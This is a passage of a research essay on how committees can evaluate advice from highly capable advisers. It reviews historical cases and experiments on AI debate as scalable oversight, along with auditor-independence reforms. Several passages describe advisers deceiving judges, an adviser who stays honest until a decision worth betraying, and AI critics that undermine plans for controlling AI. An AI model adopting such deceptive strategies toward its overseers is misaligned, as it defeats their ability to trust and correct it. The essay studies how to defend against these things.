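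Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985. In a formal grievance quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), he said that staying would have lent his technical credibility to Teller and Wood. He also accused Batzel of demoting him to an entry-level analyst and keeping him out of sight. The University of California, which ran the laboratory, called the dispute a valid difference of opinion. When it became public, the energy secretary, John Herrington, told reporters that scientists should fight such things out inside the laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Teller had already taken his view to Washington, so that rule would have favoured him.

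GAO found that the laboratory's managers, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to. In January 1984 he had told Keyworth that two of the three measured factors were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, which was, if anything, stronger than Teller's wording. The Livermore scientists whom GAO interviewed disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. Two investigators for the Department of Energy had already concluded that Teller and Wood, though optimistic, had spoken only for themselves. The officials whom Teller and Wood had advised told one of the investigators that they had not been misled.

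These findings vindicate Teller less than they seem to. GAO compared his statements with the laboratory's official ones and did not try to determine whether either side was right. The managers began to mention Super-Excalibur's brightness goal shortly after Teller's letters, so some of their agreement with him may have resulted from his own influence, which is the problem Goldman raised about followers who repeat their guru. An official whom Teller had misled would also have said that he had not been misled.

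Critics also attacked the inquiry. FoundSF's *UC Berkeley*, a hostile essay about the university's role, reports that five of the eight scientists involved in the interviews said GAO had misrepresented them. GAO refused a congressman's request for a retraction. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, GAO replied that it had accurately reported what the scientists told it, though some might have changed their minds since.

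Not long after the test that Teller had described to Keyworth, a Livermore scientist warned that the reflectors used to measure the laser's beam might be glowing from the heat of the bomb. GAO (1986) found no design flaw in the instruments, but reported that the laboratory's own analysis had raised doubts about some of the data and that the programme had many unresolved issues. In a December 1985 test with different reflectors, the laser produced at most a tenth of the output that theory required. The government stopped developing it as a weapon in 1988. In *New Director Shifts Balance Of Power At Livermore Lab*, Heppenheimer describes Teller taking Wood to the White House that summer to present a new idea for shooting down missiles to Reagan and his vice-president.

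It is much less clear that Teller persuaded Reagan. Some journalists trace the Strategic Defense Initiative to a meeting between the two in September 1982. But an official who was there thought Teller had confused the president, and Keyworth called the meeting a disaster. Reagan already disliked relying on the threat of retaliation, and the heads of the armed forces had suggested more work on defences a few weeks before his speech.

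Teller's access may have mattered more for money. In June 1985 a White House memo, since published by the U.S. State Department, predicted that he would ask for $50–80 million for underground tests, and advised keeping the laser separate from the main programme as a "hedge" against Soviet breakthroughs. Its writer had evidently learned to discount Teller's enthusiasm. Teller saw Reagan on 11 June. In September he told the general in charge of missile defence that the president had agreed to $100 million for Excalibur. The general took the money from other projects without questioning him, so Teller did not have to convince him of anything about lasers. One official asked afterwards who would want to challenge a man who said he had talked to the president.

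### The committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than most American officials had expected. American officials began to argue about whether to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, put the question to its General Advisory Committee.

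This committee was about as prestigious as a group of scientists could be. Its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi had Nobel prizes, and James Conant was president of Harvard. The eight members who met at the end of October unanimously advised against a crash programme.

They gave an imaginative and concerted effort a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. But they thought the effort would take reactor capacity away from making atomic bombs, and they were appalled by a weapon whose main use would be to destroy cities. Six of them wanted the United States to promise never to build it, hoping to set an example. Fermi and Rabi wanted the promise to depend on a similar one from the Soviet Union.

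Other physicists could check the technical part of this advice and had little to dispute in it. The rest depended on how Stalin would react to American restraint, about which physicists had no special knowledge. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said that he had listened to Oppenheimer as carefully as he could and still did not understand how one could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. Acheson was entitled to prefer his own judgement of the Soviet leadership, and doing so was hardly a failure to follow the science.

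Many people argued against the advisory committee's view. Teller and Ernest Lawrence, another Nobel laureate, lobbied for the bomb, as did the chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, and the military chiefs wanted it too. The Atomic Energy Commission narrowly sided with its advisers and passed their view on to President Truman, but Lewis Strauss, a dissenting commissioner, wrote to him directly. On 31 January 1950 Truman met for about seven minutes with Acheson and the two other officials he had asked to study the question. He asked whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, was told that it could, and decided to go ahead.

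The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, so the committee's technical forecast was sound, if slightly cautious. The design came from an idea that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had in 1951, after the approach physicists had in mind in 1949 ran into serious trouble. Earlier in 1952, another panel led by Oppenheimer had urged the government not to hold the test, and the government ignored that advice too. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, after a four-week hearing at which his opposition to the bomb was one of the issues. The Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in 1955, and nobody knows whether it would have developed one if the United States had not.

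### Access, and advice that leaders already want

None of these decisions seems to have depended much on eloquence. Cherwell's minute was a page of arithmetic, Teller apparently bewildered the president he was said to have charmed, and Oppenheimer, though famously eloquent, could not persuade Acheson. Access to the decision-maker explains more. Cherwell could give Churchill a calculation directly, while Tizard had to write to Cherwell about it. Teller wrote to people whom Woodruff could reach only in person, or not at all. If an enhanced adviser were the only one with direct access to the head of a research institute, she might not need to be unusually persuasive to prevail over critics who were right.

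However, the effect of an adviser's access is hard to separate from the effect of agreeing with the leader, because leaders tend to keep people around them whose views they like. Churchill and Reagan each had an adviser who told him that something he already hoped for was feasible, while Truman's advisers told him to give up a weapon that the military and much of Congress wanted. If Cherwell had argued for cutting Bomber Command, his friendship with Churchill might have helped him little. The quarrel over radar in the 1930s suggests that access made some difference apart from agreement, but one episode is not enough to tell how much.

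A leader who mainly accepts welcome advice is bad at telling sound advice from unsound, whoever gives it. Suppose a decision body accepts 90 per cent of the recommendations it hoped for and 30 per cent of the others, regardless of quality. If sound and unsound advice are equally likely to be welcome, the body's discrimination between them is zero. An enhanced adviser who was good at modelling her audience would know about this weakness, though she had not caused it, and could present an unsound plan as the one the members already had in mind.

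For AI safety, the danger is probably greatest when the advice is to proceed. An institute that had spent years and billions on a design would be glad to hear that it was safe. Oppenheimer's committee is also some evidence against Benson-Tilsen's hope that pressure from smarter people would restrain AI developers. In 1949 some of the most obviously smart people in the country advised restraint, and the president overruled them in a few minutes. But there were only eight of them, and other brilliant physicists disagreed. Many enhanced people all giving the same warning might be more persuasive.

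Singleton's inquiry shows that giving critics a hearing is not enough by itself, though it is not evidence about more formal procedures for rebuttal. Churchill's government had critics who were Cherwell's equals, which a body facing strongly enhanced advisers might lack. Tizard and Blackett found the weak points in Cherwell's calculation within weeks, but the people in power preferred his figures.

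Three cases are not enough to estimate, even roughly, how often leaders accept sound or unsound advice, particularly when historians have chosen them for their drama. Cherwell and Teller are notorious because their claims turned out badly. Advisers also send leaders many correct and useful recommendations that nobody writes books about. Tizard's advice to put radar first was a success, and it is remembered partly because Lindemann opposed it.

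Hindsight also makes the right answer look more obvious than it was. In the spring of 1942 the Cabinet knew that some able scientists disagreed with another, Cherwell, but not that his estimate was ten times too high. Most of the Livermore scientists who gave GAO an opinion thought Super-Excalibur was conceivable within a few years, or at least not impossible. The accounts are partial, too. Snow was on Tizard's side, and much of what is known about Livermore began as Woodruff's complaint against his employer. People who lose an argument may find it easier to believe that they were ignored than that they failed to convince.

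## Trials of structured rebuttal

Roy Woodruff had to arrange his own access to the officials who had read Teller's letters, and he never reached some of them. *Structured rebuttal* is any procedure that guarantees an opponent of the advice a hearing, regardless of whom the opponent knows. Researchers who test it usually call it debate, and most recent trials test the method that Irving and colleagues proposed for supervising AI systems.

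These researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a judge hears only one expert, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single AI model's answer is already in the judge's position. A committee that listens to one enhanced adviser is in the same position.

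### Judges who could not read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University, describes the closest test with human experts. The researchers assigned two debaters opposing answers, one right and one wrong, to a hard question about a science-fiction story roughly 5,000 words long. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, and after each round stated how likely each answer was and chose whether to continue. In consultancy, a single expert had twice the space and an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer.

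The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from the university's debating team, took turns as experts and judges. Judges began with almost no idea of the answer but chose correctly in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

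Dishonest consultants deceived the judges 40 per cent of the time. If honest and dishonest consultancies were about equally common, the overall accuracy of 74 per cent implies that judges believed honest consultants about 88 per cent of the time, a gap of 48 percentage points. Judges picked the right side in 84 per cent of debates, so they believed the debater who was wrong in only 16 per cent, a gap of 68 points. Adding an opponent therefore reduced belief in honest experts by about 4 points and in dishonest experts by 24.

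Michael and colleagues also examined the sessions in which judges chose wrongly. In 52 per cent of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent could have quoted. In debates, judges caused many of the mistakes themselves. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, before the other side could answer the argument that had swayed them. A committee could guard against this by never voting at the meeting where its opinion shifts.

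The ten-point difference only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers introduced consultancy partway through, by which time the group of participants had changed somewhat. The judges were also at a disadvantage only because they couldn't read the story, which they would have understood, whereas a committee might have all of an enhanced adviser's documents and still not follow them.

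### What happens as the experts get better

Michael and colleagues repeated both formats with GPT-4, which then argued much worse than the students. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time in debate and 80 per cent in consultancy. Using skilled people instead of the AI raised accuracy by six points in debate but lowered it by six in consultancy. Judges saw through dishonest AI consultants 87 per cent of the time, but saw through dishonest human consultants only 60 per cent of the time.

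The mistakes suggest a reason for this pattern. In 46 per cent of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which a more skilled debater would presumably have found. A more skilled dishonest consultant would be better at hiding such evidence. If the pattern continued far beyond the range tested, enhancement would make a lone adviser more dangerous but two opposed advisers more informative.

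But this comparison involves only two levels of skill, and neither six-point difference was statistically significant. GPT-4's developers had also trained it to be honest, so its poor lying may have had little to do with ability. Greater skill would also help dishonest debaters as well as honest ones.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story, with AI models as the experts, but varied the experts' skill more finely. To make an expert more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as consultants did. The judges in this part of the study were also AI models, so the results show the predicted pattern clearly, but not in people.

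Human judges faced only the most persuasive models. They were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. Unlike the judges in New York, they did not learn the correct answer after each session, so debate can help people who get no feedback. People who only read a finished transcript did as well as those who could question the debaters. A committee might therefore lose little by having the two sides argue in writing, where charm and quick replies matter little.

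Khan and colleagues think their result depends on the verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which his answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. Advisers arguing about an AI system that nobody has built would have nothing comparable to quote.

### When the judge has the same information

In two earlier experiments, published in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not significantly help people answer questions about the same kind of story. The debaters had only one or two turns, and judges could skim the story for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues suggest that the debaters felt little pressure to be truthful because they would not have to defend their claims for long, and that judges may have learned more from skimming than from the arguments.

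Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, covering reading and subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Judges did better throughout with debate than with consultancy, in which they heard only one advocate. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, and was weaker only in ability, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering alone, and the weakest judge did better alone. In these tasks, adding an opponent seems mostly to have offset the harm of hearing only one advocate.

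That damage partly reflects how researchers set up consultancy. They usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, and few real advisers are wrong so often. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at consultants who defended the answer they would have chosen themselves. That answer was correct for 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type of task. These consultants resemble an honest adviser who is sometimes mistaken. Judges found them equally convincing whether they were right or wrong, so *a* and *b* in the earlier formula were about the same. When an opponent took part, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the right ones.

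Kenton and colleagues suspect that the consultants made their honest mistakes on the hardest questions, where the judges were also weakest. An enhanced adviser's mistakes would probably follow the same pattern. On this evidence, hearing only from her would do little to help decision-makers tell her good plans from her bad ones, even if she never tried to deceive anyone.

### Judges with opinions of their own

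Members of a decision body would usually start with opinions on the question, unlike the judges of the science-fiction stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants questioned either one AI model or two arguing opposite sides, then judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as that home-made masks block less than surgical ones.

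Debate raised accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 60 per cent. The advantage of debate was about 15 points among people with mainstream views and 5 among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics was not statistically significant. People who started with the right answer changed sides about half the time when a lone consultant argued for the wrong one.

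According to rates calculated from Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges accepted the consultant's answer 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. With an opponent present, they accepted 70 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates nearly doubled, from 21 percentage points to 40, but judges also rejected more of the right answers.

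Suppose an adviser is right about 90 plans in 100, and a committee behaves like these judges. It would accept about 76 sound plans and 6 unsound ones if it heard only her, and 63 sound plans and 3 unsound ones if it also heard an opponent. The committee would gain from hearing the opponent only if an unsound plan did nearly four times as much harm as a sound one did good. That seems likely for decisions about superintelligence but not for most others. The figures are only illustrative, because a committee that trusted its adviser would probably accept more plans of both kinds.

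The newest study with human judges gives a weaker result than its title suggests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent among those who read a debate, and fell from 51 to 49 per cent among those who questioned a consultant. But guessing at random would have raised the debate group's accuracy to 50 per cent, so the debate may have weakened people's false beliefs as much as it informed them.

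| Experiment | Experts | Judges right with one expert | Judges right with two opposed experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 49% | 58% |

Adding an opponent raised judges' accuracy by about ten percentage points each time, which is surprisingly consistent for such different tasks. A substantial share of judges still chose the wrong answer, from about one in eight on the stories to two in five on the scientific questions.

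A committee can do somewhat better than its individual members. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several people who had each read a debate, accuracy rose from 43 to 62.5 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding brought no further improvement. In panels made up of copies of one AI model, discussion slightly reduced accuracy, because judges in the minority changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, minority judges changed their answers more often when they were wrong, and discussion helped.

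### A critic who is free to agree

Most of these experiments required debaters to take opposite sides, but a real reviewer may conclude that the plan is good. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic decide whether to agree with the solution. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy of that model said whether the solution was correct and why, and a weaker model acted as judge. The judge could see the whole problem, as in the tasks where Kenton and colleagues had found little benefit from debate.

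The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. Judges in those pairs endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as they did without the critic. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of just noting that the experts disagreed. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, adding a critic apparently made the judge do less checking of its own. Among the cases reviewers examined in which the judge had reached the correct verdict, it had done its own checking in at least 67 per cent without a critic, but in at most 31 per cent with one. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation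 as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two.

One written critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument hardly changed the verdicts. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not have the same effect, at least on the programming problems. A committee with limited time might therefore do better to commission one independent critique of a plan, and have its staff check each objection, than to hold a long hearing. This may not hold where the critic's claims are hard to verify, since the adviser's reply would then be the committee's best protection against a mistaken critic.

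### Courts, devil's advocates and Team B

Courts have used structured rebuttal for centuries. Michael and colleagues summarise some of the critics' complaints, including that the better advocate can win with the worse case, that American prosecutors usually have more money and easier access to forensic laboratories than the defence, and that each side can hold back evidence to surprise the other. A decision body could prevent surprises by making both sides exchange their evidence beforehand, but even equal funding would not make an adviser and her critic equally able.

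An opposing expert can also make listeners more suspicious without making them better informed. In 2008 the psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera gave mock jurors the transcript of a trial in which the defence called an expert whose research was either well or badly designed. Some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version explained what was wrong with the research. Jurors who read the opposing testimony were more likely to convict, but no better at telling good research from bad. They trusted the defence expert less, whatever the quality of her work. In a decision body, the same effect would lower acceptance of both sound and unsound advice.

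Debate helped people judge stories, but opposing testimony did not help jurors judge research. The most likely reason for the difference is that a genuine quotation can settle a dispute about a story for anyone who can read, whereas jurors need some knowledge of research methods to see that a missing control group matters. A committee considering an enhanced adviser's plan would usually be more like the jurors.

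Another common safeguard is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whatever he privately thinks. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted the group to produce more and better ideas than any of the three. A group may find it easy to dismiss objections it asked for, and an appointed critic may stop once he has done what was required of him.

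The study measured the group's thinking, not whether its decisions were correct. Debaters in New York helped judges even though they too were only playing a part, but the researchers ranked them by how far they convinced the judge, which gave them a reason to persist. AI debaters also seem more persuasive when they are sincere. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral and other contentious questions before an AI judge, and each model was more persuasive when defending the view it had expressed beforehand. But another AI model rated their arguments against their own views as clearer and more relevant. A committee that scored the quality of each argument separately might therefore favour the insincere side.

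Sincere opponents can still be wrong. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts examine the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts and write rival assessments of Soviet forces. The historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, called Team B, which included Paul Nitze, to whom Teller later wrote about his laser. Team B concluded that the CIA was too complacent about Soviet intentions, which its members had already believed before they saw the evidence.

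Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had 235, according to a 1993 article by Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise. Team B also suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed a new kind of system for detecting submarines, though the team had found no evidence of one. A later CIA review found that the agency's own estimates had already exaggerated how quickly Soviet forces were modernising, so Team B pushed the government further from the truth.

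The debate experiments could not have shown what happens when both sides are wrong, because one of the two answers was always right. Officials in 1976 heard two confident assessments and had no panel to argue that both were too high. A decision body that hears an enhanced adviser and one opponent could likewise spend all its time debating two bad plans.

### Who could oppose an enhanced adviser

Debate has worked best when the two sides were about equally able and each gained by exposing the other's mistakes. The theory of debate assumes both conditions. Most of the experiments met them by using students from the same university or copies of the same AI model, and by instructing each side to win or rewarding it for winning. With an enhanced adviser, finding an equally able opponent would be much harder than giving the two sides opposing aims.

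An unenhanced opponent would be easy to find and might sincerely disagree, but the adviser would usually outmatch him. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the model o3 won more than 70 per cent of its debates against three weaker models, even though the researchers had each model argue both sides of every question. The result of such an uneven debate depends partly on who is arguing, which makes it weaker evidence of which answer is right. However, the judge usually chose the same answer to a question regardless of which model defended it, which suggests that the judge's own opinion limited the stronger model's advantage, a protection that a committee with no opinion of its own would lack.

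A critic can be useful without matching the adviser in everything, though. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, models were better at recognising a correct solution than at producing one, and the critic had to be a better judge of solutions than the model giving the verdict. An unenhanced engineer could therefore help a committee of lawyers assess a plan she could never have devised. It is uncertain how far this extends, because the critic in every pair was as capable as the model it criticised. Elasky and colleagues also cite research by Engels and others in which debate and three other forms of oversight all worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. The engineer would be more useful on the parts of the plan that rely on ordinary engineering than on the ideas for which the committee had needed an enhanced adviser.

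A second enhanced adviser could follow the whole plan, but might share the first one's blind spots. The experiments with copies of a single model are mildly encouraging, since a copy caught many of the original's errors when its task was to check a solution instead of finding one. But when these critics were wrong, they had mostly approved faulty solutions rather than invented faults, as one would expect if they shared the original's blind spots. To a committee, such an approval would look like two brilliant people agreeing.

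The committee could give the second adviser a reason to look harder by paying her for every serious flaw she found. Payment would not remove an interest that both advisers shared, such as keeping enhanced people in charge of the research, and it might tempt her to exaggerate small faults. Alternatively, the two advisers could work through their disagreements together. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did about 6 per cent better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. An unenhanced committee might find a joint report easier to follow than an argument between experts, but it would no longer see the disagreement, which was its only sign that one of them was wrong.

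An AI critic could be as able as the adviser in some respects and could read thousands of pages without tiring. It need not share the upbringing or ambitions of enhanced people. But AI critics sometimes invent problems, as Elasky and colleagues note, and a committee that could not assess the plan might be unable to tell these from real ones. The critic might also be untrustworthy, with its own reasons to attack a sound plan for controlling AI or approve a weak one.

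A decision body could at least test these critics before relying on them. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. The body could do this by planting known flaws in old plans, mixing these with sound plans, and counting how many flaws the critic found and how many false ones it reported. But unenhanced staff could plant only flaws they understood, so the test would show little about whether the critic could catch mistakes only an enhanced person could make.

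## Rules that keep reviewers independent

A critic who can find an adviser's mistakes must also be willing to report them, and that willingness depends partly on who chooses the critic and who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers tested the effect of changing both for auditors who measure factories' pollution.

### The Gujarat audit trial

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the results were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

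Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a replacement over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories in the regions around the state's two largest cities to new rules. Under these rules, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced to repeat a fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

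Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly passed about 29 per cent of readings, and the new rules cut this by about 80 per cent. If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, they passed about 65 per cent of the excessive readings under the old rules and 14 per cent under the new ones. In the earlier formula, *b* falls from 0.65 to 0.14.

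Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

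Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved and did not just attract more honest ones. Duflo and colleagues could not test its parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. A flat fee, for instance, would do little if factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, but something else might have changed at the same time.

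An enhanced adviser whose institute selected and paid the reviewers of her plans would be like a Gujarat factory under the old rules. A decision body could copy the reform by drawing reviewers at random from a pool and paying them itself. But Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure smoke and lacked only a reason to do it honestly, while honest reviewers might still miss an enhanced adviser's mistakes. The pool of reviewers might also be much smaller than Gujarat's, which had 42 audit firms in the lottery's first year. Choosing a reviewer at random would give little protection if the only people able to follow a plan were six of the adviser's colleagues.

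Rules like these also take time to introduce. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the trial, the regulator approved the reform in 2012 but did not put it into effect until January 2015. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes the national rules India issued in August 2025, which require auditors to be assigned at random and exclude anyone with personal, financial or professional links to the project. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing the agency to run the system. A decision body would do well to set up its rules before any enhanced adviser arrives, while nobody knows whose plans they would obstruct.

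### Withholding names

Hiding who wrote a recommendation reduces the influence of prestige, which was large in the journal experiment with a Nobel laureate's paper. But it also prevents the body from consulting the author's record or finding out who employs her. The body could limit the influence of prestige and still use most of this information by having its staff assess the recommendation and put their verdict in writing before they learn the author's name.

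The staff might still guess whose plan it was. An editor could make this harder by rewriting every submission in the same style and mixing in plans from ordinary experts. But an editor who did not fully understand a plan might introduce errors, and rewriting would not disguise an idea that only one person could have had.

The body could also hide its reviewers' identities from the adviser and choose them by lot after she had submitted her case, so that she could not tailor it to them. The benefit might be small, because personal details about listeners added little to chatbots' persuasiveness. Hiding the reviewers would also prevent an honest adviser from noticing where a particular reviewer was getting lost.

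### Limits on length and time to reflect

When researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it lost its lead over champion debaters. No experiment has tested the same limit on a human adviser's written report, but the time needed to check a report is a reason to limit its length. If a report contains 3,000 factual claims and each takes ten minutes to check, one staff member would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A report limited to 200 claims would take less than a week to check.

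A short report can mislead by omission, and a difficult subject may need a long argument. The body could therefore limit the length of the main case only, require it to list every claim the conclusion depends on, and let the adviser put supporting detail in appendices. Staff would then know what to check first, but they would still rely on the adviser to list the right claims, and she might leave out an assumption she hadn't noticed making.

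Since the effect of the chatbots' arguments faded, the body could also wait between hearing a case and voting on it, if it stopped the adviser from repeating her case in the meantime. The delay may do harm, depending on what happens while the body waits.

### Forecasts and track records

A body can replace an adviser's general reputation with a measured record by asking her to state probabilities for future events and scoring her when the results come in. One common penalty is the square of the gap between the probability she gave and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If she believes that an event is 70 per cent likely, she can expect an average penalty of 0.21 if she says so and 0.25 if she claims to be 90 per cent sure. She therefore does best by stating her real opinion. The body should choose the questions, because an adviser who chose her own could build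 an excellent record on easy ones.

Gujarat's payments for accuracy worked on the same principle, and they depended on someone else being able to repeat the measurement within days. Many of the most important judgements about AI have no such check. Suppose an adviser puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. Twenty years without an accident would be weak evidence for her estimate, because the chance of that happening is 98 per cent at her rate and 82 per cent at the true one. A body may also have to decide in two years about a plan whose results will take twenty to appear. It can ask her to forecast nearer events, such as how the next AI system will do in a specified test, but skill at this may not extend to systems far more capable than any yet tested.

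An adviser who behaves well only until a particular decision is harder still to detect. Suppose one adviser in ten has aims of her own and plans to give careful, honest advice until a decision is worth betraying the body for. Her forecasts will be as good as the others', so after 500 of them the body should still see a one in ten chance that its adviser is planning this.

Auditors in Gujarat faced a simpler version of this problem. They arranged their visits in advance, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that a factory could have run its filters properly just for the day. An inspector can deal with that by arriving unannounced. A decision body could also mix invented decisions with real ones so that the adviser did not know which were real, but it would struggle to disguise a real decision about whether to build superintelligence, or to invent a convincing one.

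### A separate staff

Members of the US Congress had a similar difficulty with ordinary experts in the 1960s. George Miller, who chaired the House committee on science, said in 1963, "We have to take a great deal on faith." Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often got their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, these complaints led Congress in 1972 to create its own agency for assessing technology.

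The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published about 750 reports and other documents in just over two decades. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. It usually set out the options and their likely effects without recommending one, so that members of Congress could make up their own minds. It had up to 143 employees for much of its existence, and hired outside specialists for subjects they did not know well enough.

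OTA's most disputed work was on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that Edward Teller had promoted. In 1984 the conservative Heritage Foundation said that part of OTA had put discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile defence office and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the accuracy of OTA's report. OTA's director asked three analysts to review it. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defence. Much later, Congressman Rush Holt said OTA had seen that the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so". The reviewers may have been right, but their approval would have been more convincing if someone other than OTA's director had chosen them.

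Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, and their leaders proposed abolishing OTA as part of a promise to shrink the government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while this was still a proposal, says the objections closely resembled those raised before OTA existed. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for its budget, admitted that it had "done a good job" but said other agencies could do the same work. Other critics thought it biased, or too slow to be useful, since a full report could take 18 months or more. The agency cost about $21 million a year, and the Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) calls the saving "largely symbolic". An attempt to move most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service failed, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995, according to Representative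 Amo Houghton's tribute to it.

It is hard to tell how much the missile defence report contributed to this. Congress was cutting other spending too, and the complaints about duplication and delay went back to the 1970s. But the episode shows that a staff can be independent of outside advisers and still depend on the people it serves. Congress set OTA's budget every year, so it could close the agency by ending its funding, and it never repealed the law that created it. A decision body could protect its staff better by funding them for ten years at a time, though slow or biased staff would then be harder to remove.

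OTA could hire outside specialists when its staff lacked the expertise to assess a subject. A decision body would not have that option for ideas that only enhanced people understood, but its staff could at least tell members exactly which claims they would have to take on trust.

### Rotation and later employment

Replacing reviewers regularly is meant to prevent the loyalties that develop when people work together for years. Gujarat's old rules barred any firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors falsified their reports anyway, probably because the factory also chose the next auditor and a firm known for leniency could always find another client. Rotation alone is therefore a weak safeguard if the people under review can choose the replacements.

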